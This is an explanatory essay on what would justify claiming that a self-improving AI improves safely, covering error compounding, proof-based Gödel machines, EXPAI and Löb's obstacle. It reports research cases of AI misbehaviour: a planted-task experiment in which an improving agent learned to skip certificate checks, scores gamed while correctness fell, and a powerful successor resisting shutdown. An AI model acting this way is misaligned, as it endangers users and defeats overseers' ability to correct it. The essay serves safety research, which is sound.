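# What would justify the claim that a self-improving AI system improves safely

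## What a claim of safe self-improvement says

A self-improving AI system changes itself, or helps to build its replacement, and performs better as a result. The idea is older than any working example. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

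Language models now write code, grade text and help build later models. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes such self-improvement as coming closer to practice. A developer can often show that some score rose after a system changed itself. A developer who says that the system improves safely is claiming much more, most of it unstated.

### Changing, improving, and improving the improver

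Self-modification is a change that a system makes, or proposes, to its own code, weights, goals or training procedure. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a neural network responds. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the system better by some stated measure.

A system can modify itself without improving. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Stanford, a program organises several calls to a language model and uses the model's suggestions to rewrite its own code, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems* (Bukatin, 2024) recounts that the program improved when the model was GPT-4, though by less each time, and stalled after a few rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the program got worse.

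In Meta's self-rewarding language models method, a model writes answers and grades them, and training on those grades changes its weights to produce the next version. Gong and colleagues note that in such methods the choice of changes depends on a judge that is also changing.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that changes its successor's training. The system is a coding agent, a language model equipped to write, run and test code, and it rewrites the rule that selects which of its past attempts go into the training data for the next version. Real cases are less clear-cut. Anthropic reported that its model Claude generated more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebases in May 2026, but people still reviewed that code and did part of the research.

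Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system makes the next change. STOP qualifies in this sense, since the rewritten program does the next rewriting. Pu and colleagues use a stricter definition. At the end of cycle *t*, in their notation, a system holds a policy *h*ₜ (what it does when given a task), a bias *B*ₜ (the choices that govern how it learns) and an update function *U*ₜ (the procedure that revises those choices). One cycle then runs:

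*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ; *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

Here *A* is the learning process, *E* is new experience and *F* is feedback on earlier performance and earlier attempts to improve. The coding agent changes *h* if it adds "run the tests before submitting" to its instructions. It changes *B* if it adopts a new rule for selecting training examples. It changes *U* only if it replaces the procedure that produces such rules, for instance by searching over several candidate rules instead of adjusting one rule by counting failures. Pu and colleagues reserve the word "recursive" for systems that revise *U* and then use the revised version.

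A score that rises over ten generations does not show that the improver got better, because the old improver might have done as well with the same ten attempts. Pu and colleagues therefore ask for a controlled comparison between the later updates that the new *U* produces and those that the old *U* would have produced under comparable conditions.

### The parts of the claim

Suppose a company says that its coding agent improves safely. A version of this claim precise enough to check might be: "Over the next 100 changes to its instructions and tools, with its weights fixed, the agent will solve at least as many unseen programming tasks as today's version and will never switch off the checks that protect a network connection, as long as it works on projects like those in the test set." This version specifies what changes, how many changes the claim covers, how improvement is measured, which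 safety property must hold, and under what conditions. Evidence for one part of the claim may not support the others.

It matters which components change, because some of them affect the evidence for the claim. In the claim above, the weights stay fixed and, implicitly, so do the tests. If the agent could also edit the tests people use to judge it, a higher score might mean only that the tests had become easier.

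The measure is nearly always a proxy, something people can measure in place of what they care about. For example, the number of tasks solved on a test set is used as a proxy for usefulness to programmers. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the score used to accept changes rose while correctness, judged from outside, fell.

A safety property must be stated and supported separately from performance. Gong and colleagues say that performance gains alone do not show that a system is still safe after a change. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024) proposes two candidate properties: goal stability, where the system keeps its top-level goals through every change, and moderated goal evolution, where the goals may change but only at a modest pace. The second is much weaker than it sounds, because if each change may move the goals by a distance *d*, then *n* changes may move them by up to *nd*, even though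 every change passed inspection. This is called drift, the gradual loss of the property that matters over a series of changes that each met the standard for acceptance.

A change that looks like an improvement under test conditions can cause harm under other conditions, several versions later. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a task-performing agent and its own procedure for improving it. They planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which are website credentials not vouched for by an outside authority. The improving agent then added a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. This helps on tasks where the certificates would fail the check, but it exposes users to impostor sites elsewhere. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after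 further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

### Gates and warrants

Any such process has an incumbent, the version now in use, and a candidate, the changed version that might replace it. The gate is the rule or procedure that decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. Pu and colleagues divide a cycle of improvement into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a revision, evaluating the proposal and putting it into effect, and the gate is the evaluation step. A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects every change is sound.

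A warrant is whatever entitles someone to believe a claim, here the claim that a candidate deserves to pass. Four kinds matter for self-improving systems:

- A proof derives the claim from stated axioms by rules so simple that a small program can check every step.
- A statistical certificate uses sampled data to put an upper limit on the probability that a change is bad, given assumptions about how the data arose.
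- A test score records how a candidate performed on a chosen set of tasks. Any conclusion about other tasks is a further inference.
- A structured argument, which engineers call a safety case, starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and lays out the reasoning and evidence beneath it.

A guarantee is a conclusion that must hold, or holds with a stated probability, whenever its listed assumptions hold. Proofs and statistical certificates provide guarantees, but a test score alone does not. A safety case may contain guarantees among other things. A guarantee in this sense is weaker than one in ordinary speech. If an assumption is false for a particular system, the guarantee can still be valid, but people can't use it to conclude anything about that system.

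A system's autonomy and opacity affect how hard the gate's job is, and perhaps how strong a warrant it needs. Autonomy is the degree to which changes are proposed, judged and adopted without a person checking them. Gong and colleagues describe a similar notion, "loop closure", as how far a system generates its own tasks, obtains its own feedback and commits its own changes. Opacity is the degree to which people cannot predict what a system will do by inspecting it.

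### One change and many

Justification strong enough for one change can be far too weak for a hundred. If each accepted change has probability *e* of breaking the claim, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* changes breaks it is (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one change is bad | 10 changes all good | 100 changes all good | 1,000 changes all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
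| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A gate that is right 99 times in 100 will more likely than not let something bad through over 100 changes. Making the gate ten times more reliable allows a series ten times as long at the same risk, because the risk depends almost entirely on *ne*, the number of changes multiplied by the error rate per change.

Solving the formula for *e* gives the reliability that a series needs. For a 95% chance that 100 changes are all good, *e* must be about 0.05%. An error budget similarly caps the probability of ever accepting a bad change and divides that cap among the tests in the sequence, so a 5% budget over 100 tests allows each one 0.05%.

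Showing by observation that a gate is this reliable takes many trials. If *N* independent trials produce no failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, so a limit of 0.05% requires about 6,000 trials without a failure, sixty times the length of the series they are supposed to show is safe.

*e* also depends on how many of the candidate changes are real improvements. Suppose a gate passes every real improvement and 1% of everything else. If one candidate in ten is a real improvement, about 8% of the accepted changes are bad, but if only one in a thousand is, about 91% are bad. Real improvements may well get rarer as a system improves (the shrinking gains in STOP are weak evidence of this), and in that case an unchanged gate becomes less trustworthy over time.

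Independence is also a strong assumption. Candidates come from the same system and face the same gate, so a kind of error that gets through once will probably get through again. Suppose *e* = 1% and *n* = 100. If errors are perfectly correlated, either every change is bad or none is. The chance of a clean series is then 99%, compared with 37% under independence, but the other 1% of the time all hundred changes are bad. At the opposite extreme, every series contains exactly one bad change, and the chance of a clean series is zero. The expected number of bad changes is one in each case, and correlation changes only how they cluster. The only limit that holds for any correlation is the crude one, that the chance of at least one bad change is at most *ne*. An error budget relies on this limit, so it does not need independence.

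Later versions can also inherit mistakes, which makes matters worse in a way that none of these figures measure. In the certificate experiment, one bad instruction persisted through later versions. Gong and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which later updates build on an earlier mistake and the apparent success of the results reinforces it.

### Yudkowsky's argument for proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, turned to proof because he worried about repeated self-modification. His chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argues that being able to change its motives does not give an AI a motive to do so. He was answering the common objection that nobody can build an AI that stays benevolent, because a sufficiently powerful one could rewrite its code and break any constraint.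 As an example, he said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

An agent could still change itself by mistake, and he used computer chips to illustrate how it might avoid this. Engineers cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it ships, so they prove the design correct. A person picks the intermediate steps, a complex program fills in the formal proof, and a simple program checks it. He argued that a formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten steps. He suggested that an AI might combine the abilities of the person and the programs when it modified its own code, and verify its steps with "extreme reliability".

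He cautiously called this "one way a true AI might remain knowably stable in its goals" after a large number of self-modifications. He also pointed to a related idea, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He did not write that every step requires a proof, and he offered no calculation. He was answering people who thought the problem insoluble, so one conceivable solution was enough.

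*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing a draft paper on work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, makes the stronger argument. According to the post, each self-modification should add no significant "conditionally independent" probability of catastrophe. Average scores on a set of test problems cannot ensure this, so they are unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. The post argues that proofs can meet this requirement because they are as strong as their axioms and add no significant risk per step if the axioms are true.

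With proof, the risk of error is correlated across changes rather than independent. Someone who is 99% confident in the axioms, and in their fit to the real system, can be about 99% confident in a series of ten proved changes or of a billion. If the axioms are wrong, the entire series may be bad. A statistical method with a small enough *e* and true assumptions would work as well, though 3/*N* suggests that it would be hard to establish such a small *e* by counting successes.

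The post makes the case for proofs only in certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development. Its argument depends on code running in the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip. Claims about what a system will do out in the world can't rely on that determinism.

Bukatin doubts that the per-step risk vanishes even on the chip. A formalisation may misdescribe reality, the proof checker may have bugs, the logic may be inconsistent, and the people running the verification may make mistakes, as he says they did before the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. A bad formalisation or an inconsistent logic is a single risk that the whole series shares, but people can make a new mistake in each verification, and to that extent (1 − *e*)ⁿ applies to proofs as well. Bukatin would keep proofs where they are feasible and add testing before deployment, checks while the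 system runs, and redundancy. But he notes that people have to run a candidate to test it, and if it is more capable than anything before it and has the wrong properties, they may find out too late.

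## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves, much as the machine's proofs are about the program that produces them. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, so the case for it rests on a theorem.

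### How the machine works

The machine's initial software has two parts that run side by side. The solver does the machine's job and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code and a proof that running this program would be useful.

What counts as paying off depends on a utility function, a formula that assigns a number to each situation the machine could be in. Schmidhuber's usual example is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

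*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is everything in the machine's memory, including its program, and *Env* is the state of its environment. The reward at step *t* is *r*(*t*), and *T* is the machine's last step. E is an average over the ways the environment might behave.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it may use without proving them. The designers write these into the initial software:

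- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory from one step to the next.
- Environment axioms restrict how the outside world can respond to the machine. They can be weak ("the responses follow some computable probability distribution") or strong enough to predict every response.
- Reward and utility axioms define what computation costs, which inputs count as reward, and what total the machine should maximise.
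- Initial-state axioms list what the memory contains at the start, including the machine's own code.

The machine also needs the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability. It can contain a full description of itself because, as Schmidhuber points out, a program can include a routine that prints the program. The searcher can therefore prove things about any part of the machine, including itself.

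To search, the machine runs many small programs that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently holds, so they can't insert an invalid step. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a target theorem, which has this form:

*u*(switch to the new code at time *t*₁) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*₁)

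If the machine does not switch, it keeps running its current software, including the proof searcher, which might find a better rewrite later. The new code therefore has to do better than the old code would have done, counting any rewrites the old code would have made later.

### One rewrite, from proposal to switch

A hypothetical Gödel machine earns one point for each number it factors. Its solver takes 1,000 steps per number, and the machine has a billion steps left. One of the proof-writing programs produces a new division routine that would cut the steps per number to 500. Installing it takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine does nothing else.

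The same program now tries to prove that installing the new solver would earn more points. It takes the exact text of the old solver from the initial-state axioms. From the hardware axioms, it derives that both solvers always give the same answers and that the new one needs half as many steps. It also uses an environment axiom that another number will always be waiting, and reward axioms that convert factored numbers into points. Over a billion steps, the old solver would factor a million numbers and the new one just under two million.

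This does not yet establish the target theorem, because the old machine would also have kept searching. Suppose that after another *D* steps it would have found a solver that takes 100 steps per number. If the machine switches now, it will find that solver 10,000 steps later, and so factor 10,000/100 = 100 fewer numbers with it. Until then it factors *D*/500 numbers instead of *D*/1,000, a gain of *D*/1,000. Switching is therefore better only if *D* is greater than 100,000, and the proof has to show that the old machine would not have found such a good solver sooner. The searcher can at least reason about this, because the axioms describe its own code.

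Schmidhuber expects some of these proofs to be easy because the machine only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. His example is a change that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes negligible time to make compared with the machine's lifetime. The arithmetic above suggests that this time must also be short compared with the wait for the next good rewrite.

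Once a proof ends in a target theorem, a routine called *check* runs. The theorem concerns a switch at a particular time, say step 7,000,000, so *check* first confirms that this step is still far enough ahead. It then changes one bit of memory from 0 to 1, waits for the step to pass, and starts the rewriting program. No other instruction can change that bit or start that program. In this example the program replaces the division routine and lets the search resume, but it could also have replaced the searcher and the axioms.

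### What the optimality theorem delivers

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem covers every rewrite that meets this proof requirement. For any formally specified utility function, if the axioms are consistent (they never lead to a contradiction), starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof is only a few lines long. The machine can either switch or keep searching, and continuing to search includes every rewrite it might find later. The target theorem already establishes that switching has higher utility.

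The global optimality theorem adds little to the proof requirement, which already demands a proof that rewriting now is better than waiting. "Globally optimal" here means only better than waiting. The new program need not be the best possible one, and the machine may never find a rewrite at all. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, and no proof requirement this general can avoid that limitation.

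Consistent axioms also don't guarantee that a proved improvement is a real one, because axioms can be consistent and false. Suppose new numbers actually arrive only once every 2,000 steps. The old solver was already keeping up, so the machine has spent 10,000 steps on a proved improvement that gains it nothing. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about how often numbers arrive is false.

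Even if the axioms are true, the theorem is about expected reward, which is an average over possible outcomes. A rewrite with a 99% chance of doubling the machine's remaining reward and a 1% chance of destroying the machine multiplies expected reward by 1.98, so the machine would accept it unless waiting had a higher expected reward. After 100 such rewrites, the chance that the machine still exists is 37%, the same as with a gate that made a fatal mistake 1% of the time. The 2013 *Tiling Agents* post favoured proofs because they add no significant risk per step, but a machine that relies on proofs about expected utility can accept a risk at every step. Schmidhuber does allow for utility functions that favour worst-case performance, and one of those could block this rewrite, but only if the designers chose it.

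The designers would have to put every other safety requirement into the utility function as well. If a machine built to factor numbers could factor more of them by taking over other people's computers, a rewrite that did so would pass the proof requirement unless the utility function penalized it. Schmidhuber's examples of provably useful changes, which would also pass, include a Gödel machine deleting its proof searcher in an environment where repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might also spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it.

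The design does protect the utility function. The machine can change it only after proving that the change is useful according to the present one, so it can't switch to a function that promises easy rewards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) similarly found that, for agents in general, self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent takes the consequences of modifying itself into account and judges the future by its current utility function. The target theorem is designed to meet both conditions.

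Requiring a proof could also prevent drift. Schmidhuber argues that later changes can't undo the benefit of an earlier one, because the proof for the earlier change must account for its effects on all the changes that follow. Such a proof would be hard to produce, particularly if the new code will also be proving things, because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

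Protecting the utility function does not help if the function is wrong. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber himself later made this objection in a footnote to *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They warn that a proof-based system might perfectly optimise itself towards a flawed utility function, and that human designers lack the wisdom to produce a flawless one.

### Why nobody has built one

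One obstacle is how long the search can take. Schmidhuber's initial searcher works in phases, and in phase *i* it gives each proof-writing program 2ⁱ × *P* steps, where *P* is the program's probability. He proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program would need by itself, but that constant is proportional to 1/*P*, which grows exponentially with the program's length.

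In a language with 32 instructions, a 20-instruction program has a *P* of 1/32²⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, it won't get them until phase 110, when the search may have used more than 10³³ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take over 30 quadrillion years. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after the slow searcher had found the first proof.

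Schmidhuber recognised the problem and left open which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the searcher would not have to prove them. He also noted that important mathematical proofs increasingly relied on automated search. A better source of candidate proofs would help without weakening the proof requirement, because a proof's validity does not depend on its source.

Even a better proof search would not supply true axioms about the environment. Broader assumptions are more likely to be true, but they make proofs harder to find. Schmidhuber answers the objection that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world by saying that people can formalise uncertainty too, and that researchers routinely prove things about methods for random environments. This shows that such axioms can exist, but not that we have true ones for a robot in a kitchen or a program on the internet.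 He also grants that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have to treat even its theorems as only probably true.

Proofs are harder to find for learned components. The new division routine had to give the same answers as the old one, which is a precise claim about two short programs. A useful change to a neural network with billions of weights usually changes its answers, and the proof would have to show that the new answers will earn more reward on inputs that have not arrived yet. If the reward comes from people's ratings, the environment axioms would have to predict how people will rate answers they have never seen. A Gödel machine might still prove that a faster way of multiplying matrices leaves a network's outputs unchanged.

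Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation of the Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview about their progress. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system whose programs can read and change their own code, variables and pending operations while they run. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and lets a program inspect itself between any two, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer. A program could cripple itself but could not crash the virtual machine that ran it.

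Steunebrink thought the problem of letting a program inspect itself at any time was solved. He was still working on encoding the system's operational semantics, the exact rules for what its instructions do, inside a program that the system runs. Proofs about the machine's own behaviour depend on those rules. It was also unclear how well automated theorem provers would cope, since they normally reason about something that doesn't change, and here they would have to reason about running code that includes the prover. Steunebrink described no rewrite that the system had proved useful and then carried out.

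### Small changes judged by experience

In 2013, Steunebrink was working on both the Gödel machine and AERA, a system that grows from a small initial program. He doubted that anyone could write an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, spending a lot of time with them, testing them occasionally and correcting them when necessary.

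By 2016, Steunebrink, Schmidhuber and Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University were arguing that self-improvement could not rest on proof alone. Any formal assumptions about the real world, they wrote, will be "idealized, inaccurate, and incomplete", so a system will sooner or later meet a situation that its proofs do not cover. They also cited Löb's theorem and the computation that proof search requires. In their view, researchers had spent too much effort on whether a given change is safe and too little on how a system comes up with changes.

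"Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" proposes a class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI. Such a system stores what it knows in small units called granules. A granule can predict what will happen next, or work backwards from a goal to a subgoal that would help achieve it. The system learns by adding and deleting granules, so all its learning is self-modification.

Suppose a household robot pulls on a drawer that it predicted would open, and the drawer stays shut. To explain the failure, the robot adds a granule encoding the rule that drawers with a red light are locked. The new granule starts with a very low confidence rating, so the robot scores the granule's predictions but does not yet use it to propose subgoals. If the predictions keep coming true, the rating rises and the granule begins to affect what the robot does. If they fail, the robot eventually deletes the granule,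 ideally before it has affected anything. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) requires such changes to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. It calls the result a backward-looking "proof" of self-improvement.

People can also revise the system's goals and constraints while it runs, which partly addresses the problem of a flawed utility function. This works only if the system cannot modify the routines that generate its subgoals, whereas no part of a Gödel machine's software is protected in this way.

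Steunebrink and colleagues argue that adding a granule is safe without a proof, because granules are small, start with low confidence and record patterns that the system has observed. This is convincing when a granule is first added, because it does not yet influence action, but much less convincing once its confidence is high enough for the system to act on it. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the instruction to skip certificate checks was also a small change that captured a real pattern, and it helped on the tasks that had prompted it. Rating it by success at those tasks would therefore have raised its confidence.

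EXPAI's argument for recursive self-improvement assumes a world that is "not too deceptive and adversarial", especially if a teacher protects the system early on. Roesner and Kohno's planted tasks broke that assumption. The assumption is also so vague that people may not be able to tell when it holds. An environment axiom has to be exact, so people have a better chance of finding out if it is false.

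The 2016 proposal, EXPAI, also does not quantify the risk or provide a statistical certificate. If a granule has made 300 correct predictions and no wrong ones, the 3/*N* rule still allows a failure rate of up to 1%, and this assumes that the trials are independent and conditions stay the same. The later Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with scores on coding benchmarks, provides no statistical certificate either.

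Steunebrink and colleagues separate the question of whether a change damages existing knowledge from the question of whether it leads to actions that violate people's constraints. They use the ratings for the first question. For the second, they want a "Test Theory", a method for people to build trust in a system by teaching and testing it. Testers would set tasks that push the system close to breaking its constraints, beginning where failure would do little harm, and then decide whether to deploy it, teach it more or scrap it. This theory was still under development. In their 2016 proposal, they reported no experiments of their own and cited AERA as a proof of concept.

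A Gödel machine would make a change only after proving that it is an improvement, so it would miss every improvement it could not prove. In practice, this requirement has prevented anyone from building a working one. EXPAI can learn from incomplete knowledge and accept corrections, but it has to act on a change before anyone can know how that change turns out, and deleting a bad granule does not reverse what the robot did because of it.

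That matters more as the system becomes more powerful. Steunebrink had told Muehlhauser that it might be technically impossible to halt a flawed but powerful successor. In his 2017 slides, he therefore required the system's ethical constraints to stabilise before it could stop someone from pressing the off switch, by force or by persuasion. Once it could do that, people would be relying on tests they ran when the system was weaker.

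## Proving that a successor can be trusted: Löb's theorem and the Milawa proof checker

A system that replaces itself only after proving that its successor can be trusted has to reason about a program that may be more capable than it is. It has to judge the successor by how the successor chooses actions, because it can't work out every action in advance. Similarly, someone who could predict every move of a stronger chess player would already play as well as that player, but even a beginner can predict who will win.

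Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, call this Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In a paper announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility, ignores this limit on prediction. They therefore focused on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted that real systems would base everything they do on proofs, but saw no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

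### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a default action and a component called the suggester, which looks for something better. The suggester submits an action with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default, so the suggester can be clever and unreliable.

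The proofs use some theory *T*, meaning a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. A standard choice is ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which most of mathematics rests.

Suppose such an agent controls the heater in a greenhouse, and its default is to leave the heater off. The suggester proposes new software with a better suggester and the same theory, verifier and default. Installing it has no downside. Approval seems easy to justify, because whatever temperature the new version reads, it will either leave the heater off or choose a setting it has proved to be at least as good as off. Either way, the plants do at least as well as they would with the heater off.

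People can accept this argument because they believe that *T* proves only true statements. The agent has to carry out the argument inside *T*. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*", where *P* might be "at 5 degrees, the low setting is at least as good as off". The agent then needs *T* to prove

□*P* → *P*

or in words, "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". It needs this for every *P* that the new version might rely on, because it cannot foresee which settings the new version will choose.

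Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* already proves *P*.

Let *P* be "at 35 degrees, turning the heater to full is at least as good as leaving it off". This is false, because the plants would die. The new version should never prove *P*, but the argument for approval needs *T* to prove □*P* → *P* for every such statement, including this one. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove *P*. The same reasoning applies to every setting at every temperature, so *T* would prove that leaving the heater off is never better than any other setting. A theory that proves only true statements can't prove *P*, so it can't prove □*P* → *P* either, and the agent has no justification for installing the new software. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft.

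Löb's theorem follows from a result of Gödel's, that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves □*P* → *P*, and add to *T* the axiom that *P* is false.
2. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *P*, because otherwise *P* would be true.
3. *T* fails to prove *P* exactly when adding "*P* is false" to *T* causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory has therefore proved its own consistency.
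4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory is inconsistent. Assuming that *P* is false leads *T* to a contradiction, so *T* proves *P*.

This obstacle arises even if nothing about the new suggester is suspicious, since the agent could not use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares show that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when it tries to rewrite itself into another Gödel machine that uses the same theory.

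### What goes wrong with more trust

Logicians know how to add the missing step to *T* as an axiom, so that *T* itself includes the claim that whatever *T* proves is true. By Gödel's result, however, this makes *T* inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that full heat is good for the plants.

Fallenstein and Soares show the danger without formal logic, in what they call the procrastination paradox. They imagine an agent whose only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it can safely wait. But it faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps waiting and never presses the button.

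The paradox arises for any agent that trusts its later reasoning enough. An agent that uses ZFC avoids it, because it can't complete the argument for waiting and so presses the button. The obstacle that blocks a harmless upgrade to the greenhouse software also blocks this mistake, so any way around the obstacle has to avoid reintroducing the paradox.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way to avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem is for each version of the system to use a weaker theory than the one before. Call ZFC *T*₀. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus, for every statement, the axiom that if *T*₀ proves the statement, then it is true. *T*₂ adds the same axioms about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then approve a successor that uses *T*₆, since no theory has to prove that its own theorems are true.

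After seven replacements, the agent is down to *T*₀ and can't use the argument again. Designers who wanted a million replacements could start from *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, but they would have to choose the number in advance. Logicians usually show that ZFC is consistent by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large infinite set, exists. The same assumption implies that every theory in the series is consistent, so a longer series doesn't need further assumptions.

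Parametric polymorphism puts the countdown inside the statements being proved. The axioms mention a number κ without fixing its value. When a successor proves a statement about κ, its predecessor may conclude only that the statement holds for κ − 1. Every version can then use the same axioms. But after *n* successors, the conclusion holds only for κ − *n*, and the rule stops working at zero, so any particular value of κ still allows only a limited number of replacements. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar worked on a related technique, model polymorphism, for the HOL theorem prover in a 2015 paper. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers that paper and two others.

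Fallenstein also found an infinite series of theories in which each theory, *Tₙ*, proves that certain theorems of the next, *Tₙ*₊₁, are true. Because the numbers go up instead of down, an agent can justify replacements indefinitely. All the theories prove only true statements, which prevents the procrastination paradox. However, *Tₙ* proves the truth only of theorems that make a checkable claim about every number of steps, such as "for every *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by step *t*". A finite amount of evidence could refute such a claim but not confirm it.

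"This setting is at least as good as off" is not obviously a claim of that form, since it compares two totals over an unlimited future. Fallenstein and Soares convert it by making later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the steps are weighted 1, ½, ¼ and so on. After three steps, all later rewards together are worth at most ¼. The comparison then becomes a claim about every pair of times: the expected reward under the new setting up to the first time, plus the most that could still follow, is at least the expected reward under "off" up to the second. A computer can check any one pair, provided it can calculate the expected rewards exactly. That might be possible in a greenhouse simulation, but it is much harder to see how an agent would do it for the world outside. Fallenstein and Soares outline the proof but do not work through all its details.

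Agents could also assign probabilities to statements instead of requiring proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed such a system to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein found that it was vulnerable to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a later way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as computation continues. It has a form of self-trust. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, then under that supposition it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90% now. This guarantee holds only in the limit, as computing time grows without bound, so it does not establish how far to trust the system at any particular time. It also covers only beliefs, while an agent choosing a successor needs a guarantee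 about decisions.

An agent's properties "tile" if its successors keep them, and their successors do too. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best in advance instead of choosing afresh after each observation. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. This removed one obstacle, but Armstrong had not shown that such agents tile.

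One difficulty is how much an agent must know about its later choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of undated research notes, weakens an assumption the 2025 work made about this knowledge. In the notes' derivation, an error of ε in knowing which choice will later look best adds only ε to the final result. That is encouraging for one replacement, but the errors could still add up to drift over many. The notes include the caveat that the derivation does not guarantee tiling.

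In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. The 2025 results have moved the problem closer to the usual way of modelling decisions, but they are sketches about idealised agents and cannot yet be used to approve a change to a working AI system.

### A program that replaced its own proof checker

Milawa is a working program that replaces part of itself on the basis of proofs. It is a theorem prover, which means that it helps people find formal proofs and then checks them. Jared Davis built it for his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin and described it in his thesis defence, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009). Milawa starts with a proof checker that accepts only the most elementary steps and ends, at the eleventh level, with one that accepts the output of powerful automatic methods.

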